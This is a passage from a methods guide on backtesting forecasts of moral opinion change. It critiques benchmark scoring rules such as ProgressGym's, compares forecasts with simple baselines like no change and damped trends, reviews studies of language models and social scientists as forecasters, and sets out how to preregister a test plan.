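
For each century, a prediction thus gets credit for its best match in that century or any later one. In an invented example, three methods are given the record up to the 17th century, and each makes one prediction. The table shows each prediction's similarity to the next four centuries and its resulting score for the round.

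| Prediction | 18th | 19th | 20th | 21st | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the 18th century | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 3.20 |
| Closest to the 20th century | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Closest to the 21st century | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 3.80 |

The first prediction is the best forecast of the next century but gets the lowest score. The third has a similarity of only 0.65 to the 18th century, but it scores 0.95 for that century because the rule counts its match with the 21st. It scores 0.95 for the 19th and 20th centuries for the same reason. A method can therefore score well without getting the date right, and it scores highest by resembling the end of the record as early as possible.

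Qiu and colleagues designed the rule to give later centuries more weight. The last century is a candidate in every comparison, while the first is a candidate in only one. They regard foresight as a sign that a model has learned the direction of change and has not overfitted to one period. Adopting later values too soon is not an error for their purpose, which is to anticipate moral change, but it should count as one when testing whether a method can predict when views will change.

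A method that returned the 21st century's values in every round would get full marks without predicting anything. This makes the look-ahead leak from Llama 3's modern training text more serious, because any modern values that remain in a method's output bring it closer to the 21st century, the only century that counts in every comparison.

The method's designer also controls how far ahead to predict. ProgressGym's extrapolation algorithms have a parameter K for the number of centuries ahead. Qiu and colleagues treat K as part of the algorithm, so the scoring rule doesn't depend on it. Their pseudocode for the task takes a number of prediction steps as an input but never uses it. A designer can try several values of K and submit the one with the highest score.

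An appendix gives the maximum score as 45, which implies 45 terms because each term is at most 1. However, the printed pseudocode would produce 81 terms when run over nine rounds and nine starting centuries. The benchmark may count only starting centuries from the current round onwards, since 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45. Converting a score into an average similarity requires checking the number of terms in the code. A round in which the model gives no usable answers scores zero, so a low total can come from a broken model as well as from poor predictions.

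A tester could restore the dates by publishing the full table of similarities between each round's model and every century, which the benchmark already computes. Readers could then see how well a method did one century ahead, two centuries ahead and so on. The method would also have to state which century each prediction is for.

### Pairs of years chosen by a rule

A fixed rule for choosing dates removes much of the tester's freedom. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana et al., 2026) used one to test whether language models know how attitudes have changed. It took 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme and, for each question and country, paired the oldest available year with the newest. For the World Values Survey, the newest year had to come from the latest wave, 2017–2022. The rule gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries.

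The rule can produce a horizon of ten years or of more than thirty. The social survey programme asked its health questions in 2011 and 2021, whereas its questions on family and gender roles run from 1988 to 2022. Saha and colleagues grouped their main results by how much opinion had changed rather than by the time between surveys.

Six models estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer in each of the two years. The distance between two sets of percentages was how far answers would have to move along the response scale to turn one set into the other, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. A prediction counted as accurate if this distance was at most 0.10. Scoring excluded the quarter of question–country combinations that each model had the least information about, judging by its prediction when the prompt named no year.

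The table shows how often both predictions in a pair were accurate, as a range across the six models. The last column uses the prediction without a year for both dates, which amounts to assuming that nothing changed. The pair counts are from before the removal.

| Actual change in opinion | Pairs | Both dated predictions accurate | Same undated prediction accurate for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
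| Stable (up to 0.03) | 2,607 | 54–80% | 64–88% |
| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 5,535 | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 1,828 | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 390 | 10–20% | 0% |

Naming the year made the models less accurate on average when opinion changed little, and more accurate only when the change was strong or very strong. The zero in the last row is unavoidable, because a single prediction can't be within 0.10 of two sets of answers that are more than 0.20 apart.

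In 80–87% of the pairs with at least a moderate change, both predictions were also closer to the same survey's answers than to the other's. Each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9–15% of these pairs. When a model predicted some change in a strongly shifted pair, the median predicted change was 38–50% of the real change.

This is a test of recall. The newest surveys date from 2022 and all six models came out in 2024 or later, so the models could have learned about both years from their training text. A high score might therefore reflect only recall, and a model with a low score might still forecast well from data in its prompt. A model's answers for different years stay so close together that writing "in 1990" in a prompt is a poor substitute for a cutoff. A genuine forecast by a language model has to concern dates after its training text ends, which leaves only short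 horizons.

The grouping by size of change also uses information that no forecaster has, since nobody in 1988 could have known which questions would shift very strongly by 2022. Saha and colleagues report every group, but a tester who reported only the strongly shifted questions would be choosing them by their outcome, and would make the no-change baseline look much worse than it is.

### Setting the horizon in practice

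The horizon should match the intended use of the forecasts. Someone who wants to know in 2026 what people will think in 2050 needs a test of forecasts made about 24 years ahead. Success two years ahead would mostly show that opinion moves slowly, and success a century ahead might depend on different causes.

The record may be too short for the horizon that the user needs. If a method needs ten years of data before its first forecast, the General Social Survey leaves 1982 to 2024 for testing. That span has room for only one complete 24-year period, compared with three separate 12-year periods or seven 6-year periods. A tester can run the 24-year test from every feasible cutoff, but has to say that it covers little more than one independent stretch of history. Results at shorter horizons are better supported, but using them to justify a 24-year forecast assumes that the method's skill lasts.

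The tester should name the main horizon before seeing any results, then report every other feasible one. A useful table has one row per horizon, with the number of forecasts, the number of non-overlapping periods, and the errors of the method and each baseline. When comparing horizons, the tester should also show results for the cutoffs that the horizons share. A 24-year forecast checked against the 2024 survey can't start later than 2000, while a ten-year forecast can start as late as 2014. Unless the rows use the same cutoffs, a difference between them may only reflect the extra cutoffs available at the shorter horizon.

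Pooling the horizons into one figure can hide the result a user needs. In the invented example in the first section, the method's errors from the 2000 cutoff were 5 points at ten years and 8 at twenty, against 6 and 7 for the drift baseline. The method beat the baseline at ten years and lost to it at twenty, but the pooled skill ratio is 13/13 = 1.0. Errors also tend to grow with the horizon, so long-range forecasts can dominate a pooled average even when they are few. In the strong-trend example, the four-step forecast accounts for 90% of the no-change baseline's combined squared error at one and four steps. A tester who needs a single figure should fix the weight of each horizon in advance and report the weights and the separate results alongside that figure.

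## Choosing the baselines

In the invented example from the first section, one forecast had a skill ratio of 2.2 against no change but only 1.2 against drift. Most of its apparent skill came from extending the past trend, which the drift baseline also does. Beating each baseline rules out one simple explanation for a good score, so a moral backtest needs several baselines.

### Six baselines and what beating them shows

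In that example, approval was 30% at the 2000 cutoff and 41% in 2010. The method predicted 36%, which was 5 points too low. The table compares that prediction with those of six baselines.

| Baseline | Forecast for 2010 | Error | Skill ratio | What beating it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 11 | 2.2 | Any foresight at all, including plain trend-following |
| Drift | 35 | 6 | 1.2 | Foresight about when a trend speeds up, slows or turns |
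| Smoothed, damped trend | 34.8 | 6.2 | 1.2 | Foresight beyond the rule that trends fade |
| Average of similar questions | 38 | 3 | 0.6 | Foresight about this question and not just its topic |
| Always more liberal | "Up" | None | Tie | Foresight about which questions go against the general movement |
| Method's own forecasts, shuffled in time | Needs several forecasts | – | – | Foresight about when change happens |

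The damped trend starts from the current level of opinion, ℓ, and its current slope, b. Both are averages over recent surveys that give more weight to the latest ones, so a single odd survey has less influence. The forecast h steps ahead is

ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)·b

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the trend fades. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced this method in 1985, and it has been a standard rival in forecasting research since then. The table uses its simplest form, with the 2000 figure as the level, the previous decade's rise of 6 points as the slope and φ = 0.8.

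The General Social Survey's question on same-sex relations shows why damping matters. With the ten-year slopes from the earlier tables and φ = 0.9 per year, the damped trend from the 2010 cutoff predicts about 52% for 2024, which is 3 points too low. The undamped line was 7 points too high and the no-change forecast 12 points too low. From the 2018 cutoff, the damped trend misses by 9 or 10 points, the undamped line by 13 and the no-change forecast by 2. A tester can make the damped trend look good or bad by adjusting φ, so they should estimate φ from data before the cutoff.

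The average of similar questions baseline adds the average change on related questions before the cutoff to the last observed position. The 38% in the table is based on an assumed average rise of 8 points in approval on five related questions in the 1990s. The method did worse than this baseline, although it did better than the other three numerical ones. A tester can also use the related questions' average change *after* the cutoff. No forecaster could have known that figure, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows whether the method predicted anything about the question beyond the change it shared with related questions.

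The "always more liberal" baseline predicts only the direction of change, so the tester scores it by how often that direction is right. For acceptance of same-sex relations, it correctly predicts the direction of change by 2024 from nine of the twelve cutoffs between 2000 and 2022. A method that gets 75% of directions right on that question therefore does no better than this baseline, which uses no data.

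### Twelve scores on ProgressGym

A single baseline can have strong and weak versions. ProgressGym's *lifelong* method trains a model on each century's preferences in turn, without projecting them forward. Qiu and colleagues describe it as extrapolation of order zero, which makes it a no-change forecast. Their *extrapolative* methods project the preferences one or two centuries ahead and then train the model on the projection.

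Each method has an iterative version, which continues from the model trained on the previous century, and an independent version, which restarts from the initial model every time. Qiu and colleagues ran both versions with two training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model on choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the choices. The twelve scores on PG-Predict, which rewards resemblance to later centuries, were as follows.

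| Method | Version | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong (no change) | Iterative | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong (no change) | Independent | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order extrapolation | Iterative | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order extrapolation | Independent | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Second-order extrapolation | Iterative | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Second-order extrapolation | Independent | 29.5 | 29.8 |

Second-order extrapolation with RLHF scored 29.5 in its independent version. This is 75% above the no-change forecast with the same version and technique (16.8), 27% above the iterative no-change forecast with RLHF (23.3), and 7% below the best no-change forecast, the iterative one with DPO (31.7). An author could report any of these comparisons, but a user can learn only from the third that the method does not improve on the best simple alternative.

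The table has four matched pairs in which only the extrapolation differs between a second-order forecast and a no-change forecast, which seems the fairest kind of comparison. The 75% comes from the one pair that extrapolation wins. The no-change forecast wins the other three, by 22% with iterative RLHF and by about 5% in both versions with DPO. Extrapolation wins 13 of the 32 possible pairings of an extrapolative score with a no-change score, and in all 13 the no-change forecast used RLHF.

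The RLHF no-change forecasts also did badly on PG-Follow, another of the benchmark's tasks, which rewards a model for matching the current century. Looking ahead should bring no advantage on this task, but second-order extrapolation with RLHF scored 6.8 in its independent version, against 4.3 and 3.6 for the two no-change versions. With DPO, the no-change forecasts scored 7.0 and 6.9. Qiu and colleagues attribute the extrapolation's advantage to greater stability, since some training runs damage a model's ability to follow instructions and its scores collapse. Much of the 75% may therefore reflect training that went wrong.

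The formula for the projections also does not match the accompanying text. The formula sets the M-th difference between successive centuries to zero, where M is the order. If M is 1, the next century's preferences equal the last observed ones, which is again a no-change forecast, and if M is 2, they continue along a straight line. The text describes polynomials of order M, which would make the two projections a straight line and a curve. If the code follows the formula, first-order extrapolation is the same as the lifelong method, and the gap between 16.8 and 27.2 is only variation between training runs. The table gives no margins of error to compare the gap with.

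Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They also noticed that scores rose or fell steadily from no change to first order to second order in 7 of 10 comparisons, when about 3.3 would be expected by chance. They offer the p-value of 0.02 only as a rough guide because they tested the pattern on the data that had suggested it. It would be useful to add a row to the table for the initial model with no further training. That model might score well without following history, since the scoring rule rewards the modern values that Llama 3 starts with.

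### Weak baselines in machine learning

Weak baselines have misled researchers in better-studied areas of machine learning. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2023) found that a one-layer linear model generally outperformed several elaborate neural networks across nine datasets. The paper also tested a no-change forecast, which repeats the last observed value. This forecast did poorly on electricity use and road traffic, which have strong daily cycles, but beat all the elaborate networks on exchange rates. Moral opinion has no daily cycle, so exchange rates are probably the closer comparison.

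*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 76 articles whose authors claimed that machine learning solved such equations better than a standard numerical method. In 60 of them (79%), the comparison used a weak baseline, such as a slow numerical method when a much faster one existed, or a numerical solution far more precise than the machine-learning one and therefore slower to compute. McGreivy and Hakim recommend comparing speed only at equal accuracy, or accuracy only at equal speed, and always using an efficient numerical method as the baseline.

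Even a strong baseline can lose if the tester chooses which datasets to report. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque et al., 2024) ranked forecasting methods on many datasets and found that an author who reports only four, which is typical, could choose them to present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The equivalent choice in a moral backtest is which survey questions to score.

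Later work suggests that the difficulty persists. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato and colleagues (2025) trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets and found that small changes to the experimental set-up or the error measure could change which of the leading models performed best.

### Experts against simple forecasts

A tournament for social scientists provides the best evidence on how hard simple baselines are to beat before the outcomes are known. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports its two rounds, which the psychologist Igor Grossmann and others organised during the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of American data and submitted 359 sets of monthly forecasts for the following year. In November, 120 teams received six more months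 of data and submitted 546 sets for the remaining six months. The organisers registered every forecast publicly before the outcomes came in.

The twelve series covered life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and attitudes towards Asian Americans, African Americans and women's careers. Each of the last three topics had one measure of stated attitudes and one of automatic associations. These six series are the closest of the twelve to moral opinion.

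The main score was the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = (average error of the forecasts) / (average month-to-month change in the earlier data)

A value above 1 can occur even when the experts beat a no-change forecast, because the denominator is the error of a no-change forecast one month ahead, while the numerator includes forecasts up to twelve months ahead. If a series follows a random walk, typical errors grow with the square root of the horizon, and a no-change forecast would average about 2.4 over the twelve months. The denominator also comes from calm months before the pandemic. A direct comparison with simple forecasts over the same months is a better test, and the organisers compared the experts with the historical average, a random walk and a straight line.

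| Standard for success | Series in which scientists met it, May 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate than all three simple forecasts | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| More accurate than the average of the three | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| More accurate than a crowd of 802 members of the public | 4 of 12 | Not tested |

The number of successes depends heavily on whether the experts have to beat every baseline or only the average one. The average is easier to beat because one bad baseline can worsen it. In November, the scientists' errors on polarisation were about twice those of the straight line. The organisers fitted each line to a randomly selected stretch of the history, so the simple forecasts weren't particularly strong. Even so, when they compared only the five best teams in each series with a simple regression line, the line had the smaller error about half the time.

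All five November successes concerned racial attitudes or associations between gender and careers. Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. The forecasts covered an exceptional year, and the Forecasting Collaborative accepts that scientists might do better in normal times.

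Grossmann and colleagues also tested a less demanding kind of prediction in a related project, which PsyPost covered in *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023). Hutcherson and colleagues (2023) published the project's four studies in *American Psychologist*. In spring 2020, they asked 717 scientists and 394 other Americans which direction various social and psychological measures would move. On average, the scientists did no better than chance or than the other group. Six months later, scientists asked to judge what had already happened were still at chance.

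These forecasters found it hard to beat simple baselines, so if a method easily beats every baseline in a historical test, the test should be checked for look-ahead leaks.

### Separating direction from timing

A method can predict the general direction of change correctly but not its timing. The shuffled baseline tests for this by assigning the method's own predicted changes to the wrong periods. In the invented example, approval rose by 4, 6, 11 and 6 points over four decades. The table compares two other methods that forecast one decade ahead from each cutoff.

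| | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | Average error | Average error over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change | 4 | 6 | 11 | 6 | | |
| Method A | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Method B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Shuffling triples method A's error, so its forecasts contain information about timing. It doesn't change method B's error, because method B predicts the same rise every decade. But the test has little power on short records. Four forecasts have 24 possible orders, and two of them (the true one and the one that swaps the two sixes) fit equally well, so even method A's nearly perfect timing gives a p-value of 2/24, or about 8%.

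*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used a shuffled baseline to study what language models have learned about cultural change. It used 40 countries that the World Values Survey covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. Ten survey measures place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from concern with survival to self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality.

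GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash were asked what share of a country's people would give each answer in a given year. Every question was repeated ten times, and the averaged results were placed on the same map as the survey answers.

Daryani and colleagues classified each country's path by dividing the straight-line distance from start to finish by the total distance travelled. The result is 1 for a path that never turns and close to 0 for one that returns to its start. They calculated an interval for each country's value by resampling the survey's respondents. A path counted as a reversal if its whole interval lay below 0.5 and as directional if its whole interval lay above 0.7. They fixed both thresholds before computing the intervals. They also set aside four countries that had hardly moved.

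This gave ten directional countries and seven candidate reversals. On a second measure of the same values, Vietnam moved in nearly a straight line, so it was reclassified as ambiguous. That left six reversals and twenty ambiguous countries.

When a prompt named the country but no year, the models placed it close to its latest surveyed position. The average distance was between 0.15 and 0.24, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country. The models were less accurate about change:

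| | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real movement captured, directional countries (median) | 45% | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| Sharp turns at the right survey, out of six reversals | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Of these, turns with at least half the real movement | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from the true order over shuffled orders | 0.085 | 0.049 | 0.123 | 0.003 |

The models reproduced only four of 24 reversals with both a sharp turn and a reasonable amount of movement. They also showed more movement in the four stable countries than the surveys did, although four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

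The last row of the table comes from the shuffled baseline. For each interval between surveys, Daryani and colleagues measured agreement as the cosine of the angle between the direction a model predicted a country would move and the direction it actually moved. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They then shuffled each model's steps across periods and subtracted the average agreement after shuffling.

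They needed this baseline because nearly every country had moved towards secular and self-expression values. Over the whole period, the models' movements were within 90 degrees of the real ones for 83–92% of countries, but a model could achieve this by moving every country the same way. The gain from the true order was clearly above zero for Gemini and just above zero for Claude, while the 95% intervals for GPT and Qwen included zero. Qwen captured the largest share of the movement in directional countries, but there was no sign that it tracked when the movement happened.

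Most of the countries had only three surveys, so each had two steps between surveys, which can be swapped in only one way. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, the gains were larger, and GPT's was also above zero. When Daryani and colleagues instead dropped nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's gain remained clear.

Like the ChronoCulture study, this tests recall rather than forecasting. The shuffled baseline is also not enough for a real backtest. If fast change in one period tends to follow fast change in the period before, a method that copies the last change will beat its shuffled version. A tester therefore also needs the damped trend as a baseline.

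### Which account of moral change to test against

The choice between no change, a damped trend and "always more liberal" also depends on what one thinks moral change is. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history shows people slowly discovering moral truths. He gives three reasons why the change in attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and empire "is not a 'random walk'": the changes fit a single outlook centred on equal respect for persons, they have continued in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every society. He thinks the simplest explanation is that liberalism in this broad sense is correct and people can to some extent recognise that, in which case moral beliefs would converge as beliefs about astronomy have.

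If Huemer is right, a forecaster should expect opinion to keep moving towards the liberal answer. His evidence has a selection problem that also affects backtests, because he chose the issues after seeing how they turned out. He writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. Yet he also says that people in ancient Greece would have been more likely to accept homosexuality than people in strongly Christian or Islamic communities today, which implies a long illiberal shift at some point.

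The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Testing Moral Progress*, on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, that learning should not produce steady trends. A rational person who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their confidence in a claim from 60% to 70% should already be 70% confident. Any remaining change must come as a surprise, so a rational learner's expectations follow a random walk and the best forecast is no change. Hanson added that people should learn from one another across borders, so moral learning can't explain much of the difference between countries at any one time.

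The argument works best for a single reasoner. A survey percentage combines many people's views, and a new moral argument may take decades to reach them all, so approval could rise predictably even if each person responded rationally on hearing it. Someone who already knew the truth could also predict which way other people's views would move as they learned it.

Hanson thinks wealth explains the trend. Richer countries score higher on one of the main dimensions along which national values differ, and countries move up that dimension as they grow richer. Huemer had objected that the wealthy aristocrats of the past were not liberal, but Hanson replies that many things vary with wealth between societies but not within them. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where rich and poor families in the same society have similar numbers. On this account, the baseline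 is a forecast based on the economic growth that people expected at the cutoff, since using the growth that followed would be a look-ahead leak.

In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Jeroen Hopster also disputes Huemer's conclusion and argues that the historical record better fits the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, asks whether there is a trend to explain. He imagines a culture's values as 26 numbers between −1 and +1 that follow a random walk. People at the end of the walk approve of the values they happen to hold, so the past looks to them like imperfect progress towards the present. If history has an arc, cultures far from the correct values should tend to move towards them, and cultures near them should stay close or return after moving away. Schwitzgebel proposes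 checking this across many cultures and centuries.

His sceptical story has a measurable effect on a backtest. Suppose that opinion follows a random walk with normally distributed steps, and that the tester labels as "progress" whichever direction it moved over the whole record. The change after the cutoff is part of the total change, so the two tend to have the same sign. If the cutoff comes after a fraction ρ of the record, they agree with probability

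1 − arccos(√(1 − ρ)) / π

The rule "always towards progress" can look accurate on data with no direction if the tester defines the liberal answer as the one that gained support over the whole series. On a random walk with no drift, the rule is right about the direction of change after the cutoff 90% of the time when the cutoff is a tenth of the way through, 75% when it is halfway and 60% when it is at nine tenths. To avoid this, a tester can take the definition of the liberal answer from a source written before the cutoff.

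An anonymous commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested a third possibility, a random walk with momentum, in which change tends to continue in the direction it starts. Such a walk would look like an arc for a long time, even though no direction was special at the outset. Schwitzgebel agreed and said this was why he would rather compare cultures than follow one. The damped trend is the baseline that matches this kind of walk.

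| Account of moral change | Implied forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rational learning, or a plain random walk | The last observed position | No change |
| Random walk with momentum | Recent movement continues and fades | Damped trend |
| Discovery of moral truth | Movement towards the liberal answer | Always more liberal |
| Values follow wealth | Movement in step with expected growth | Trend based on income |

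Two accounts in the first row share a baseline, so no backtest score can separate them. The other accounts can give similar forecasts for decades and then diverge sharply after a reversal. For example, acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 62% in 2021 to about 55% in 2024. If opinion closes 2% of the remaining gap to full acceptance each year, it will reach about 63% in 2034. For the same year, a no-change forecast gives 55%, and a damped trend that continues the fall since 2021, with φ = 0.9, gives about 41%.

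That last figure depends on three years of data. If the tester instead measures the slope over the decade from 2014, the slope is positive, and the same formula gives between 58% and 59%.

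## Writing the test plan before seeing results

Rules for choosing cutoffs, horizons and baselines protect a test only if the tester settled on them before seeing any scores. The tester can show this through preregistration, which means depositing a written analysis plan with a service such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted that dates it. Once the plan is public, readers can compare it with the finished paper.

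### What the designer already knows

Psychologists who preregister an experiment usually write the plan before the data exist. In a moral backtest the data already exist, and the designer knows roughly how history went, including that Britain abolished slavery. Writing the plan first can't remove that knowledge. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) make the same point about tests of investment strategies in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*. They argue that only live trading is a true test, because researchers have lived through the period they hold back.

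A designer who knows the history may still not know how the method will score. Knowing that slavery ended doesn't reveal how far a program's forecast for 1850 will miss, or whether a damped trend would have come closer. The designer may not have seen the coded data either. Someone who plans to have the moral views in 5,000 old sermons graded has no series to look at until the graders finish.

Researchers can sometimes guess a result from general knowledge before running the test. Anyone who knows that acceptance of same-sex relations rose for two decades can guess that a trend line will beat the no-change baseline over most of that period. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), a template for plans that use existing data, says that researchers who already know the result of a planned comparison should drop it or move to another dataset.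 Those with only indirect knowledge can go ahead, but have to disclose what they know.

By that standard, a designer who has seen that a trend line beat a no-change forecast from nine of thirteen cutoffs on the same-sex relations question can no longer preregister that comparison. Knowing only that slavery ended doesn't prevent a designer from preregistering a comparison of forecast errors.

### What the plan has to settle

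The plan first describes the data. Van den Akker and colleagues ask each author for the dates on which they downloaded and first opened the file, because the file's owners may have edited it since. The plan also defines how to convert answers to numbers, for example whether "sometimes wrong" counts as approval. Arnott and colleagues treat each such choice as equivalent to trying an extra variable. They regard it as a red flag if a researcher could have scaled the data in ten ways and used the one that happened to perform best.

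The plan then lists the moral questions and the reason for including them. Choosing questions by a rule is better than picking favourites, but a rule can also select by outcome. By 2002, few people still supported laws against marriage between black and white Americans, and NORC stopped asking about such laws after that year. A rule that admits only questions still in use would therefore leave out one of the largest moral changes in the survey.

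The rules for cutoffs and horizons should be precise enough that a stranger applying them would arrive at the same dates. The plan should specify the baselines just as precisely, including the number of years in the drift estimate and how the tester sets φ in the damped trend. Otherwise the tester can tune the method carefully and leave the baselines untuned. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same risk in machine learning.

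The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts get that many, while a model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. In a moral backtest, counting a forecast as correct if it falls within 10 points of the observed value would be similarly generous on questions where opinion barely moves.

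The test plan needs a rule for missing periods because surveys rarely fall in the years the tester wants. NORC has no 2020 figure for same-sex relations, so a ten-year forecast from 2010 has no target. Using the 2021 survey instead would add one forecast to the thirteen ten-year forecasts and raise the trend line's skill ratio from about 1.4 to 1.5, because the line did unusually well from 2010 to 2021.

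The plan then defines success. In the worked example by van den Akker and colleagues, a hypothesis about religion and volunteering has full support if all three analyses pass, partial support if one or two pass, and none otherwise. To pass, an analysis needs a p-value below 0.01 and an effect above a stated size. Daryani and colleagues similarly fixed the thresholds for a reversal before computing their intervals. Finally, the plan lists the results that the tester will publish whatever the outcome.

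### A sample plan

The following plan is for an invented method that forecasts answers to the General Social Survey from earlier answers alone.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deposit | OSF, 2 November 2026, public immediately |
| Claim to test | The method predicts ten-year changes in moral opinion better than simple forecasts do |
| Data | Cumulative file for 1972–2024; release number and download date attached |
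| Prior knowledge | Designer A has seen charts on same-sex relations and marijuana. Designer B has used the survey to study religion. Neither has run the method on real answers |
| Coding | Share giving the most permissive answer, among people who gave an opinion, with NORC's weights |
| Questions | Every question on whether an act is wrong or should be legal that NORC first asked by 1974 and used in at least ten surveys by 2018; list attached |
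| Cutoffs | Every survey year with at least ten years of earlier answers and a target at the stated horizon, no later than 2018 |
| Horizon | Ten years; four and twenty years reported separately |
| Sealed final period | Surveys from 2021 onwards, scored once at the end |
| Baselines | No change; drift over the previous ten years; damped trend with φ estimated before each cutoff; average change on the other listed questions over the previous ten years |
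| Score | Absolute error in points, averaged over cutoffs and then over questions; skill ratio calculated from the averages |
| Missing periods | No substitute years and no interpolation |
| Failed runs | If the method gives no forecast, the no-change forecast takes its place |
| Success | Skill ratio of at least 1.1 against every baseline, and a gain over the damped trend that fewer than 5% of simulated histories without skill can match |
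| Partial result | If the method beats only no change, the paper will call it trend-following |
| Always reported | Every error by question, cutoff and baseline; number of non-overlapping decades; log of trials; all amendments |
| Exploratory part | Results by topic and age group, under a separate heading |

On the same-sex relations question, these rules give eleven cutoffs from 1984 to 2008, which cover only three separate decades. Even a method with real skill could therefore fail the simulation test. The required ratio of 1.1 is a judgement, and another tester might reasonably ask for 1.2. Van den Akker and colleagues also admit that the smallest effects of interest in their example are based on intuition. The date on the plan at least shows that the tester chose the number before seeing the result.

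### Existing templates and how well plans work

The template by van den Akker and colleagues has 25 questions. Besides the matters above, they cover what each author has published from the dataset, how the authors will treat outliers and what they will do if a model fails to run. The template ends with a statement that no other plan exists for the same hypotheses and data. Mertens and Krypotos offer a shorter template with ten questions in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*.

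Hofman and colleagues divide the plan for a predictive model into two parts. Before any training, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before the final test, the researcher records the finished model and its settings, states whether anyone has looked at the test data, and lists any changes to the first part. This division suits a moral backtest because the designer can keep improving the method after fixing the rules of the test.

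Six doctoral students in machine learning tried the template, each with 90 minutes to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to one way of preparing the data. When asked what they would do if the model did worse than expected on the test data, three described steps that reused those data, even though they had just used a procedure meant to prevent this. Six students' answers to a hypothetical question can't show how common such reuse is.

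Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality* (2021), Claesen, Gomes and colleagues examined the articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they could not clearly identify the final version and seven because basic details were missing. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan throughout and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one undisclosed change, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Claesen and colleagues counted no change when a vague plan was compatible with the paper, so their figures may be too low.

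Later research also found that studies often depart from their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson's team found 92 published papers among 385 registered studies of electrical activity in the brain, and only 15 of the 92 followed their plans completely. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 plans with the resulting articles. More than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, more than half added a new one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction.

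A public plan is still useful when researchers depart from it. *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a psychology paper about pledges, in which the study is described as "pre-registered" in the abstract. The paper's statistical evidence did not come from the planned analysis. There was no mention of this in the paper, but outside readers could discover it by comparing the paper with the plan.

It is less clear that preregistration has made results more reliable. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no plan. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, although they more often included a power calculation. The comparison was not randomized, and many of the plans may have been too loose to constrain the researchers. A plan is therefore weak evidence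 that a moral backtest is reliable until someone has compared the plan with the paper.

More detailed templates are tedious to fill in but seem worth using. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked methodological details, but plans written on more comprehensive templates typically came closer to giving all the information needed to carry out the study.

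### A protocol from finance

The protocol by Arnott and colleagues has seven categories, most of which carry over to moral backtests.

| Category | Advice for investment research | Use in a moral backtest |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Have an economic reason before looking at the data | State why the method should predict moral change |
| Multiple testing | Record everything tried, including combinations of variables | Carries over fully |
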